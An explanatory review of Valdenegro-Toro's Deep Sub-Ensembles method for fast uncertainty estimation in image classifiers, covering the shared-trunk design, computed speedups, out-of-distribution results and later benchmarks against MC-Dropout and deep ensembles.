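# Matias Valdenegro-Toro's Deep Sub-Ensembles for fast uncertainty estimation in image classification

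## What problem does the method address, and how does it work?

*Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2019) proposes a method for estimating how far to trust an image classifier's predictions. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. The method is a stand-in for a deep ensemble, which runs several complete networks on the same image and averages their outputs. A sub-ensemble needs less computation because it has a single copy of the network's early layers and several copies of only the last ones.

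Such methods are needed because a classifier can assign a high probability to an unreliable prediction. Its last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, even for images of things that belong to none of the classes. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it twelve images of a 1, each rotated a little further than the last. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the middle images, the probability of 5 could be very high, but it varied widely when they repeated the prediction with small random changes to the network.

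Two years later Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that overconfidence was common even on ordinary test images. Their 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the two nearly matched in a five-layer network of 1990s design. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its detection network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstruction ahead. This only works if the network's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong.

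The 2017 finding no longer holds for every classifier. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer designs and found them underconfident on familiar photographs. Three older designs tended towards overconfidence, which got worse as the test images became less like the training data. Valdenegro-Toro's experiments use networks of the older sort, built from rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work attributing much of the overconfidence far from the training data to these units. Overconfidence was therefore a real problem for the networks he used, whether or not he was right that most neural networks are overconfident.

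Valdenegro-Toro was particularly concerned with robotics, and a project on autonomous harbour cleaning partly funded the work. A robot that acts on a stream of camera images needs a warning that a label may be wrong before it acts on that label, so the warning must come in close to real time, but the best-known methods for producing these warnings are slow.

### Why the standard methods need several passes

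Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7, and further training won't settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as when a digit classifier receives a photograph of a cat. More training data of the right kind would reduce this uncertainty.

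A single prediction does not separate epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty. The usual way to estimate the epistemic part is to compare several models that all fit the training data but have different weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The models should agree where the training data determined the answer, but can differ elsewhere.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, built deep ensembles by training several networks of the same design, five by default, and averaging their predicted probabilities. Each network started from its own random weights and trained on the full set of images in a different random order. Giving each network a random resample of the images instead, a standard technique with other kinds of ensemble, made performance worse. Such a resample contains only about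 63% of the distinct images, and deep networks generally do better with more data.

MC-Dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani left it on and ran the same image through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. They then averaged the outputs and treated their spread as uncertainty. They used up to 1,000 passes for their plots but noted that far fewer, such as ten, gave a reasonable estimate of the average.

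According to *UfM* (2026), a paper on depth estimation, an ensemble of N networks requires N training runs, N stored copies of the weights and N passes for every image. MC-Dropout trains and stores only one network, but it still needs N passes for every image. Gal and Ghahramani pointed out that these passes can run in parallel, so they take no longer than a single pass. This requires enough idle hardware, however, and the total amount of arithmetic stays the same. A small computer on board a robot may have little capacity to spare.

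Measured delays partly support this. In *GroupEnsemble* (2026), a study of object detection in street scenes, a single model took 10.7 milliseconds per image, MC-Dropout 18.4 and a deep ensemble 53.4. The single model could therefore process about 93 images a second and the ensemble about 19. Whether 19 images a second is enough depends on the robot. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, describes the delay from repeated passes as prohibitive for both MC-Dropout and deep ensembles.

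Ensembles are still widely regarded as the empirical state of the art for uncertainty estimation, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). This makes a method that keeps the ensemble but removes part of the computation appealing.

### Sharing the trunk

Valdenegro-Toro observes that a network can be split in two. The early layers, the trunk T, turn the image into features, which are lists of numbers that represent what is in the picture. The remaining layers, the head K (his "task network"), turn the features into class probabilities. For an image x, the whole network outputs K(T(x)).

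The procedure for a sub-ensemble with N heads is as follows:

1. Choose where to cut, and train the complete network K(T(x)) once in the ordinary way. This yields the trunk and the first head.
2. Freeze the trunk, so that later training cannot change its weights.
3. Attach a new head with random starting weights to the frozen trunk, and train it on the same full dataset. Only the head's weights change.
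4. Repeat step 3 until there are N heads.
5. To classify an image, run the trunk once, pass its features to every head, and average the probabilities: f(x) = (1/N) Σ K_i(T(x)).

The first head differs slightly from the others because it was trained together with the trunk, so the trunk's features suit it. Each later head is trained on those same features after they have been fixed. All the heads are trained on the same images, unlike those in Bootstrapped DQN, an earlier design with a shared trunk. The heads differ from one another because of randomness in their starting weights and in the training process.

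The published procedure trains the heads one after another, but they could be trained in parallel on several processors, since no head depends on any other once the trunk is frozen. The later training runs adjust fewer weights than training a full network would, though the training images still have to pass through the trunk. Valdenegro-Toro thought that training the trunk and all the heads together could shorten training, but left this for future work.

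A sub-ensemble saves computation at prediction time because it runs the trunk only once. Let t be the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning individual sums and multiplications, needed to run the trunk, and k the number needed to run one head. A full ensemble of N networks takes N(t + k) FLOPs, while a sub-ensemble with N heads takes t + Nk. Suppose the head accounts for a tenth of a single network's computation. A sub-ensemble with five heads then takes 1.4 times as much computation as a single network, while a full ensemble of five takes 5 times as much, so the speedup is about 3.6. With fifteen heads the speedup is 6.25, and it stays below 10 however many are added, because the heads come to account for nearly all the computation. If the head accounts for half of the network's computation, the speedup stays below 2.

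The position of the cut matters a great deal. If it is near the output, extra members require almost no additional computation, but they share most of their weights and have fewer ways to differ. Moving the cut further back makes the method more like a true ensemble, but also brings the computation closer to that of one. The 2019 paper tests several cuts, labelled SE-1 to SE-4, with more of the network in the head as the number rises.

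### Measuring the result

To find out how much quality the shortcut gives up, one needs ways of scoring uncertainty. Five measures recur in the literature on sub-ensembles.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct class, usually averaged over the test images. The penalty is 0.105 when the correct class has probability 0.9 and 4.6 when it has probability 0.01, so NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues favoured it because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that, on average, a model gets the best score only when its probabilities equal the true ones.

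Calibration error, or expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Guo and colleagues describe sorting the predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin, and averaging the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. If a model makes 100 predictions with 0.8 confidence and 70 are right, the gap in that bin is 0.1. A low ECE does not make a classifier useful, since one that gave each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 on every image would have an ECE of zero.

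Predictive entropy can be calculated for a single image without knowing its correct label. The formula is H = −Σ f_c ln f_c, where f_c is the averaged probability for class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. With two classes, the maximum is 0.693 (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification*, 2022).

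Disagreement is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual members' predictions. Many papers call this difference mutual information. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes the standard interpretation, in which the members' average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty and the difference, which is zero when the members agree, represents epistemic uncertainty.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score separates unfamiliar images from images like the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The uncertainty score can be predictive entropy, disagreement or any other number assigned to each image.

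Predictive entropy and disagreement are easy to confuse, and a sub-ensemble with two heads and two classes is enough to pull them apart:

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the heads | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

In the first row, neither head gives any class a high probability, while in the second, each head gives a high probability to a different class. The averaged prediction is the same in both rows, so the predictive entropy, which depends only on that average, is also the same. Only disagreement distinguishes the two cases. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which two sets of predictions both have a predictive entropy of 1.09, but one has a disagreement of 1.09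 and the other has a disagreement of zero.

Disagreement is also an imperfect measure. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that it can stay low when members differ but each spreads its probability widely. For example, two heads with outputs of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) pick opposite classes, but their disagreement is only 0.020.

To detect out-of-distribution images, Valdenegro-Toro's 2019 paper uses predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and flags an image if the value is above a threshold. He reasons that one class will dominate the prediction for a familiar image, while the probabilities for an unfamiliar one will be spread almost evenly across the classes. This is a sensible way to build a detector, but it doesn't show how much the heads differ. A single network also has a predictive entropy, so a sub-ensemble could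 reach a high AUROC on that score even if its heads hardly disagree.

### Publication

Valdenegro-Toro wrote the 2019 paper at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Bremen. The centre's record lists it at the fourth Bayesian Deep Learning Workshop, held in Vancouver on 13 December 2019 as part of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The paper is short, and Valdenegro-Toro describes the results as preliminary.

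Four years later, Valdenegro-Toro (2023) published a revised version, *Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, which dropped image classification from the title. It appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Computer Vision (CVF, *LatinX in AI Research Workshop @ ICCV 2023*, 2023). The revision adds a reason to expect the method to work, based on the hierarchy of layers in convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time of the first paper. Early layers pick up simple patterns such as edges and textures, and later layers combine these into shapes specific to a class. If separately trained networks would all learn much the same edges and textures, then training the early layers afresh for each ensemble member is mostly wasted effort, and all members can share one set. The abstract states this as an expectation that the hierarchy "should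 allow for feature reuse across ensembles", and it gives the same speedup figures as in 2019.

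## What did Valdenegro-Toro's own experiments show?

Valdenegro-Toro compared sub-ensembles with deep ensembles of the same network on three standard datasets of small images. The sub-ensembles always misclassified more images, though some came close to the deep ensembles on negative log-likelihood (NLL). The sub-ensembles needed less computation, but those that came closest on NLL saved the least.

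### The networks and the cuts

Each collection has ten classes, and he used a different network for each collection. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, he built a small network with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and two fully connected layers, which combine the results. For CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, he used ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with shortcut connections that carry signals past pairs of layers. Eighteen of its layers form three stacks of six. For SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers, he used a network in the style of VGG, an older and plainer design. This network has four modules followed by two fully connected layers. Each module has two convolutional layers and a pooling layer that halves the width and height of its input.

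| Dataset | Variant | What each head contains |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SE-1 | Both fully connected layers |
| MNIST | SE-2 | The same, plus the second convolutional layer |
| CIFAR-10 | SE-1 | The classification layer and the last stack |
| CIFAR-10 | SE-2 | The same, plus the middle stack |
| SVHN | SE-1 | Both fully connected layers |
| SVHN | SE-2 | The same, plus the fourth module |
| SVHN | SE-3 | The same, plus the third module |
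| SVHN | SE-4 | The same, plus the second module |

The same label can therefore mean different things on different datasets. For example, SE-1 copies a whole stack of convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 but none on SVHN. Valdenegro-Toro tested only sub-ensembles and deep ensembles, varying the number of members from 1 to 15 for both.

### Error and negative log-likelihood

On MNIST, all the variants had an NLL comparable to the deep ensemble's. SE-2 also had a comparable error, while SE-1's was higher. SE-2 leaves only the first convolutional layer in the trunk. In the network as Valdenegro-Toro describes it, that layer accounts for only about 1% of the computation, so fifteen heads require nearly as much computation as fifteen full networks. The MNIST experiment therefore tests only whether the procedure works, and he treats it as preliminary.

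On CIFAR-10, the sub-ensembles' error was around 2% higher than the deep ensemble's, and their NLL was only slightly higher, particularly for SE-2. Valdenegro-Toro calls the increase in error small, but does not specify whether the 2% is in percentage points. If it is, the loss is substantial. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNet-20, reports that a single ResNet-20 misclassified 8.75% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so two points would be nearly a quarter of its mistakes. Ensembles usually improve accuracy by less than that. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues averaged ten networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error fell by about a sixth, from 22.2% to 18.7%. The same proportional gain on CIFAR-10 would be 1.4 points, so a two-point loss would more than cancel it.

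The choice of cut mattered most on SVHN, where the error rose more markedly as the heads got smaller. Adding heads brought almost no improvement in NLL for SE-1 but clearly improved it for SE-2, and from SE-3 onwards the NLL was very similar to the deep ensemble's.

A model can match another on NLL and still make more mistakes, if it makes the extra ones with low confidence. A mistake that leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.4 has a penalty of only 0.92. A few extra mistakes of this kind may be acceptable for a robot that ignores doubtful labels, but the error rate matters more for one that acts on every label.

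Valdenegro-Toro also plotted calibration curves for SVHN. He concluded that both methods were calibrated, and that they started out underconfident with a single network and became more confident as he added members. The gain in confidence is surprising because the highest averaged probability is at most the average of the members' highest probabilities, so averaging can't make a prediction more confident than its members are on average. His figures also show the deep ensemble's mean entropy on SVHN images rising from 0.054 with one member to 0.130 with fifteen, which means its predictions became less certain. He gives no calibration errors (ECE) that would resolve this discrepancy.

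### The size of the speedup

He estimated cost in FLOPs and defined the speedup as the FLOPs of a deep ensemble divided by those of a sub-ensemble with the same number of members. A simple formula gives the speedup for any cut. If r is the head's share of a single network's FLOPs, a sub-ensemble with n members costs as much as 1 + (n − 1)r networks, and

speedup = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The speedup can never exceed n, and it approaches a ceiling of 1/r as n grows.

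The 2019 paper does not list r for any network, but the layer sizes are enough to calculate it. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters needs 9 × (input channels) × (output channels) × (output positions) multiply-adds. In ResNet-20's last stack, five of the six layers have 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 8 × 8 output positions, so each needs 2.36 million. The first layer has 32 input channels and needs half as many, which brings the stack to 13.0 million. The middle stack also needs 13.0 million, because its layers have half the input and output channels but four times the positions. The first stack needs 14.2 million and the opening layer 0.4 million, for a total of 40.6 million.

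Vu, Wen and Nehoran (2020) got the same total in *How Not to Give a FLOP*. The survey *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) lists 40.81 million. Two small convolutions on the shortcuts would account for the difference. This is a common variation and barely changes the shares.

The last stack is therefore 32% of the network, and the last two are 64%. The table applies the formula to these shares and to the SVHN network, assuming 3 × 3 filters there too, as is usual in VGG designs. The table's values are calculated from the layer sizes, not measured in the paper.

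| Network | Variant | Head's share (r) | Cost of 15 heads, in single networks | Speedup, 5 members | Speedup, 15 members | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | SE-1 | 32% | 5.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-20 | SE-2 | 64% | 10.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| VGG-like | SE-1 | 0.15% | 1.02 | 5.0 | 14.7 | about 650 |
| VGG-like | SE-2 | 11% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| VGG-like | SE-3 | 44% | 7.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
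| VGG-like | SE-4 | 76% | 11.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

For ResNet-20, the calculation agrees well with the speedups of 1.5 to 2.5 in the abstract and the maximum of 2.7 in the text. But Valdenegro-Toro credits the 2.7 to SE-2, which is almost certainly a slip for SE-1. Each SE-2 head contains an SE-1 head plus another stack, so SE-2 cannot be faster, and its speedup stays below 1.6 with any number of members. His account of MNIST is also inconsistent, giving SE-2 three layers in the description of the set-up and two in the results.

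For SVHN, the abstract reports speedups of 5 to 15 "with a small increase in error and NLL". With fifteen members, a speedup of 15 would require heads that used no computation, and even 14.5 requires a head with less than 0.25% of the network's computation. SE-1 meets this limit because it copies only the fully connected layers, which account for about 0.15%. It is also the variant whose NLL hardly improved as he added heads. A single network is also 15 times as fast as an ensemble of fifteen, so the top figure is little evidence of the method's value.

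The other variants on SVHN better show the trade-off between NLL and compute. SE-2 clearly improved the NLL and takes about a sixth of the compute of a deep ensemble of fifteen. SE-3, the first to come very close to the deep ensemble's NLL, still takes about half. The paper's text gives a similar range for these two, with speedups of up to 2 to 5 times.

Sub-ensembles save less memory than computation because the later layers of these networks do little arithmetic per weight. In ResNet-20, the last stack accounts for 32% of the multiply-adds but about 76% of the 0.27 million weights. Fifteen SE-1 heads and their trunk therefore need about 77% of the storage of fifteen full networks. The limited memory saving hardly matters for a network as small as ResNet-20, but it could matter for a larger one on a robot's computer.

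### Telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones

Valdenegro-Toro then took the ensembles he had trained on SVHN and ran them on the test images of both SVHN and CIFAR-10. The two sets have the same image size and no classes in common. With predictive entropy as the uncertainty score, he obtained these results:

| Members | AUROC, sub-ensemble | AUROC, deep ensemble | Mean entropy, sub-ensemble (SVHN / CIFAR-10) | Mean entropy, deep ensemble (SVHN / CIFAR-10) |
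|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.787 | 0.051 / 0.195 | 0.054 / 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.986 | 0.043 / 0.867 | 0.112 / 1.325 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.994 | 0.042 / 0.986 | 0.125 / 1.589 |
| 15 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.040 / 1.009 | 0.130 / 1.665 |

The deep ensemble and the sub-ensemble both did much better than a single network, with most of the improvement coming from the first five members. The sub-ensemble then levelled off at a lower value than the deep ensemble. With fifteen members, the sub-ensemble gave the unfamiliar image lower entropy than the familiar one in about 27 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with about 4 for the deep ensemble.

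The entropies explain much of the difference. With ten classes, equal probabilities would give an entropy of 2.30. On the unfamiliar images, the deep ensemble reached 1.67, which corresponds to an even split among about five classes. The sub-ensemble reached 1.01, or between two and three classes, so its heads still made fairly confident predictions about things that were not in their training data.

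In the first row, where each method has one member, the sub-ensemble scored 0.655 and the deep ensemble 0.787. With one member, both methods are a single network trained in the ordinary way, so the gap of 0.132 can only reflect differences between training runs. It is almost six times as large as the gap at fifteen members. The paper reports one set of values for each method and no measure of their spread, so some of the deep ensemble's advantage with more members could also be due to chance. In a sub-ensemble, the effect of a poorly trained trunk would persist as members were added, because every head uses the same trunk.

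Comparing the methods at equal numbers of members also ignores how much compute they use. A deep ensemble of five scored 0.986, better than a sub-ensemble with fifteen heads at 0.973. Whether this counts against the method depends on where the network was cut, which the table of results does not specify. By the calculation above, fifteen SE-3 heads use as much compute as 7.1 networks, and fifteen SE-4 heads as much as 11.7. If he used either, the deep ensemble of five scored higher with less compute. Fifteen SE-2 heads use only as much as 2.5 networks, so the fair comparison would be with a deep ensemble of two or three. With SE-1, it would be with a single network, and the sub-ensemble would have a large advantage for almost no extra compute.

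Valdenegro-Toro did not report AUROC for deep ensembles of two, three or four networks, which could be strong competitors. In the ImageNet experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, NLL fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.867 with two and 0.789 with ten, so the second network alone brought over half of the total improvement. A sub-ensemble that needs as much compute as two or three networks has to beat a deep ensemble that already has most of the benefit. Valdenegro-Toro plotted error and NLL against FLOPs, which is the right kind of comparison, but did not do the same for out-of-distribution detection.

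### Dependence on the trunk

Since every head relies on the same trunk, he also tested how much the trunk's quality matters. He trained ten SE-1 sub-ensembles from scratch and compared the error of each trunk model with that of the finished sub-ensemble. The two errors were strongly correlated, as were their NLLs, although he gives no correlation coefficient. Some correlation is inevitable when the heads are small, because the trunk then largely determines the prediction. The correlation may be weaker for variants that copy more layers, but he did not test those in this way.

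A badly trained trunk affects every member of a sub-ensemble, whereas one badly trained network in a deep ensemble of fifteen contributes only a fifteenth of the average. Valdenegro-Toro suggests that the trunk may need more careful design and training. One could, for example, train several complete networks and keep the trunk of the best. This would add no computation at prediction time, but it would reduce the computation saved in training, and the rejected networks could themselves have formed a deep ensemble.

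### Gaps in the tests

Valdenegro-Toro calculated the speedups as ratios of FLOPs and did not time any of the models. Vu and colleagues describe FLOPs as a proxy for efficiency that depends only on the network's architecture, so the count is the same on any hardware. The time saved could be much smaller on a processor with enough idle capacity to run fifteen networks at once. Valdenegro-Toro left measurements on CPUs and GPUs for future work.

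He also planned tests on ImageNet and on regression, which predicts quantities instead of classes. The largest images he used in 2019 were 32 × 32 pixels, and his only test of out-of-distribution detection used one pair of datasets in one direction. In the abstract of his 2023 version, Valdenegro-Toro cites only ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the VGG-like network on SVHN, and doesn't mention ImageNet, regression or measured times. He compares sub-ensembles with deep ensembles more firmly there, writing that a sub-ensemble "effectively works as an approximation" of a deep ensemble.

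The 2019 paper doesn't measure MC-Dropout either, and only states that ensembles have surpassed it. There was good evidence for this in the case of full ensembles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that ensembles did better than MC-Dropout on MNIST and SVHN when the number of dropout passes equaled the number of networks in the ensemble. They had also trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, as Valdenegro-Toro later did, and found that MC-Dropout made overconfident predictions on the unfamiliar images. But a sub-ensemble is a weaker approximation of a deep ensemble, and could perform worse than MC-Dropout.

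## How has it done against MC-Dropout and full ensembles in later tests?

*Multi-Loss Sub-Ensembles for Accurate Classification with Uncertainty Estimation* (Achrack, Kellerman and Barzilay, 2020) compared sub-ensembles with MC-Dropout and deep ensembles about a year after the original paper. Its results are mixed, and some of the numbers cannot be right, so it is now mainly of historical interest. A much larger benchmark from November 2026 is better evidence. Its results are unfavourable to sub-ensembles, but it tested them only in their smallest form.

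### The 2020 comparison

Achrack and colleagues trained the trunk and all the heads in a single run, which Valdenegro-Toro had left for future work. They gave each head its own loss function, the quantity that training minimises. One head might use squared error, for example, and another a loss that treats its outputs as amounts of evidence for each class. They conjectured that each head would benefit from what the others contributed to the shared trunk. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, their version trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training images), while the ordinary sub-ensemble trained for 300 and then another 80 per head.

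They used two to four members, and gave MC-Dropout the same number of passes. The table shows accuracy followed by calibration error (ECE):

| Network and dataset | Members | MC-Dropout | "Deep ensemble" | Sub-ensemble | Multi-loss version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, SVHN | 4 | 0.965 / 0.050 | 0.963 / 0.037 | 0.962 / 0.652 | 0.966 / 0.262 |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.823 / 0.055 | 0.873 / 0.029 | 0.861 / 0.034 | 0.875 / 0.100 |
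| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 0.669 / 0.029 | 0.709 / 0.074 | 0.609 / 0.101 | 0.679 / 0.040 |
| Xception, ImageNet | 2 | 0.581 / 0.011 | 0.801 / 0.028 | 0.802 / 0.030 | 0.832 / 0.029 |

On CIFAR-10, the sub-ensemble came close to the deep ensemble and beat MC-Dropout on both measures. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its accuracy was ten points below the deep ensemble's and six below MC-Dropout's. The multi-loss version was the most accurate of the four on every dataset except CIFAR-100. The paper's results include calibration errors (ECE) of 26.2% on SVHN and 10% on CIFAR-10 for this version, although the text gives a maximum of 5% on those two datasets and ImageNet.

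"Deep ensemble" is in quotation marks in the table because its members came from one training run instead of the usual separate ones. Achrack and colleagues trained one network, continued for 30 more epochs, and picked the best few versions from those epochs. These versions shared their starting weights and nearly all of their training, so they had much less opportunity to differ than separately trained networks. Achrack and colleagues also averaged the versions' weights to make a single network, a technique called stochastic weight averaging. That network was slightly more accurate than the ensemble on CIFAR-100 (0.713 against 0.709) and ImageNet (0.816 against 0.801), and it needs only one pass per image.

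MC-Dropout was at a disadvantage too. They switched off half the units after each block of layers and averaged only two to four passes, although Gal and Ghahramani had suggested that about ten give a reasonable estimate. With two passes on ImageNet, MC-Dropout was more than 20 points less accurate than any other method. They also chose which version of each model to evaluate by its accuracy on the test images, which makes all the accuracies look better than they would be on new images. They checked whether extra heads improved accuracy, but only for the multi-loss version on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

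The sub-ensemble's ECE of 0.652 on SVHN suggests a failed setup. In Valdenegro-Toro's own SVHN experiment, ECE never rose above 0.051. The later sub-ensemble classified 96.2% of the images correctly, so a gap that large between accuracy and confidence means its average confidence was only about 0.31. This doesn't look like a misprint, because the paper's Brier score is consistent with it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which the paper averages over the classes. A model that always gave the correct digit a probability of 0.31 and split the rest evenly would score 0.053, and the paper reports 0.051. The average predictive entropy on correctly classified images was also about 2.06, close to the maximum of 2.30. Something had made the probabilities nearly uniform, although the correct digit usually still had the highest one.

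Other Brier scores in the paper, between 0.022 and 0.042 on ImageNet, are impossible. The squared differences for one image can add up to at most 2, so their average over ImageNet's 1,000 classes cannot exceed 0.002. Overall, the comparison gives weak support for preferring sub-ensembles to a badly configured MC-Dropout on CIFAR-10, and very little evidence about how they compare with true deep ensembles.

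### The 2026 benchmark

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) presented a software package for uncertainty estimation and used it to compare 23 methods. Deep ensembles and sub-ensembles had ten members each, and MC-Dropout used 100 passes. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already pretrained on that dataset, and for CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch.

Their sub-ensembles copied only the final linear layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes this as the extreme case of networks that branch from a shared trunk. Both the method and the software allow more layers to be copied, and the documentation for probly lists the number as a setting, with one as the default.

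The last layer of this ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 scores, using about 2 million of the network's roughly 4 billion multiply-adds. Nine extra heads of this size add about half a percent to the computation, so the fair comparison is with a single network.

These are the AUROCs for out-of-distribution detection, averaged over three runs:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Single network | MC-Dropout | Deep ensemble | Sub-ensemble |
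|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Similar | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.783 | 0.681 |
| ImageNet | Clearly different | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.820 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 0.872 | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clearly different | 0.912 | 0.894 | 0.928 | 0.498 |

The sub-ensemble came last of the four methods in every row. On CIFAR-10 it was no better than chance, even on images that the other methods separated easily. BatchEnsemble, which also takes less compute than a full ensemble, did better. It shares most of its weights between members but rescales them differently for each one, and it scored 0.875 on the similar images for CIFAR-10 and 0.751 on those for ImageNet.

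The ImageNet averages hide large differences between datasets. The "clearly different" images came from two collections, one of surface textures and one of plants and animals. On textures, the sub-ensemble scored 0.815, ahead of MC-Dropout at 0.769 and close to the deep ensemble at 0.825. On plants and animals, it scored only 0.651, against 0.791 for MC-Dropout and 0.815 for the deep ensemble. So disagreement between one-layer heads can be useful, but a user could not rely on it without knowing what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

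The deep ensemble may also have underperformed on ImageNet because all ten networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning. Networks trained separately from scratch would probably have made more varied predictions.

### Rejecting doubtful predictions

Hofman and colleagues also tested selective prediction, in which a model declines to classify the images it is least sure about. They rejected a growing share of the images, starting with those with the highest predictive entropy, and measured accuracy on the rest. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when the model makes fewer mistakes and when the images it gets wrong are rejected first.

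| Dataset | Single network | MC-Dropout | Deep ensemble | Sub-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.902 |

On CIFAR-10, the sub-ensemble matched the single network and scored slightly higher than MC-Dropout. So although its disagreement was useless for detecting unfamiliar images, the sub-ensemble still made sound predictions, and their entropy ranked them well. The single network already scored 0.993, which left little room for improvement, but the deep ensemble closed more than half of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

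On ImageNet, the sub-ensemble trailed all three, and much of that deficit came from using entropy as the uncertainty measure. When Hofman and colleagues instead ranked the images by one minus the highest averaged probability, the area above the sub-ensemble's curve shrank from 0.098 to 0.075, equivalent to raising its score from 0.902 to about 0.925. That is close to the single network and better than MC-Dropout with any of the three measures they tried. Entropy depends on how the probability is spread over all 1,000 classes, while the alternative depends only on the top class. The choice of measure clearly mattered for sub-ensembles on ImageNet, although Hofman and colleagues conclude that it hardly matters for selective prediction.

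### Choosing what to label

The sub-ensemble's best result against its rivals came in active learning, where a model starts with a few labelled examples and repeatedly chooses which others a person should label next. Hofman and colleagues had each method request labels for the examples with the most disagreement, and averaged its test accuracy over the rounds:

| Dataset | Random choice, single network | MC-Dropout | Deep ensemble | Sub-ensemble |
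|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenML 156 | 0.875 | 0.655 | 0.783 | 0.847 |
| OpenML 6 | 0.934 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.794 | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.808 |

OpenML 156 is a synthetic table of numbers with five classes, so it doesn't test image classification. The sub-ensemble beat MC-Dropout and the full ensemble there by a wide margin, but a single network that chose its examples at random did better than all three. Disagreement was evidently a poor way to choose examples on this dataset. The sub-ensemble may have beaten the other two because its disagreement was less informative, which would have made its choices closer to random. Disagreement worked better on OpenML 6, a table of measurements of handwritten letters, and on CIFAR-10, and the sub-ensemble came last of the three ensemble-like methods on both.

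### Other measures of disagreement

Hofman and colleagues repeated the out-of-distribution tests on the same trained models with two other measures, to check whether the formula for disagreement had caused the chance-level result.

The first measures how much more probability each head gives its own top class than it gives the class favoured by the averaged prediction. It is exactly zero when all the heads have the same top class, even if their confidence differs. With this measure, the sub-ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed between 0.504 and 0.506. The second takes the squared distance between each head's probabilities and the average, so it registers any difference between heads. It raised the sub-ensemble's AUROC to between 0.534 and 0.544, depending on which unfamiliar images were used. The deep ensemble scored between 0.889 and 0.938 with the same measure.

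The formula therefore explains little of the failure on CIFAR-10. More likely, the heads gave nearly identical outputs, which left almost no disagreement to measure. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) describes how heads on a shared trunk tend to converge toward the same function. On ImageNet, where the sub-ensemble had done better than chance, both alternatives made its detection worse.

### Why 0.502 does not refute 0.973

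In 2019, Valdenegro-Toro reported an AUROC of 0.973 for a sub-ensemble with fifteen heads. That experiment and the benchmark measured different things, so his result doesn't contradict the benchmark's 0.502.

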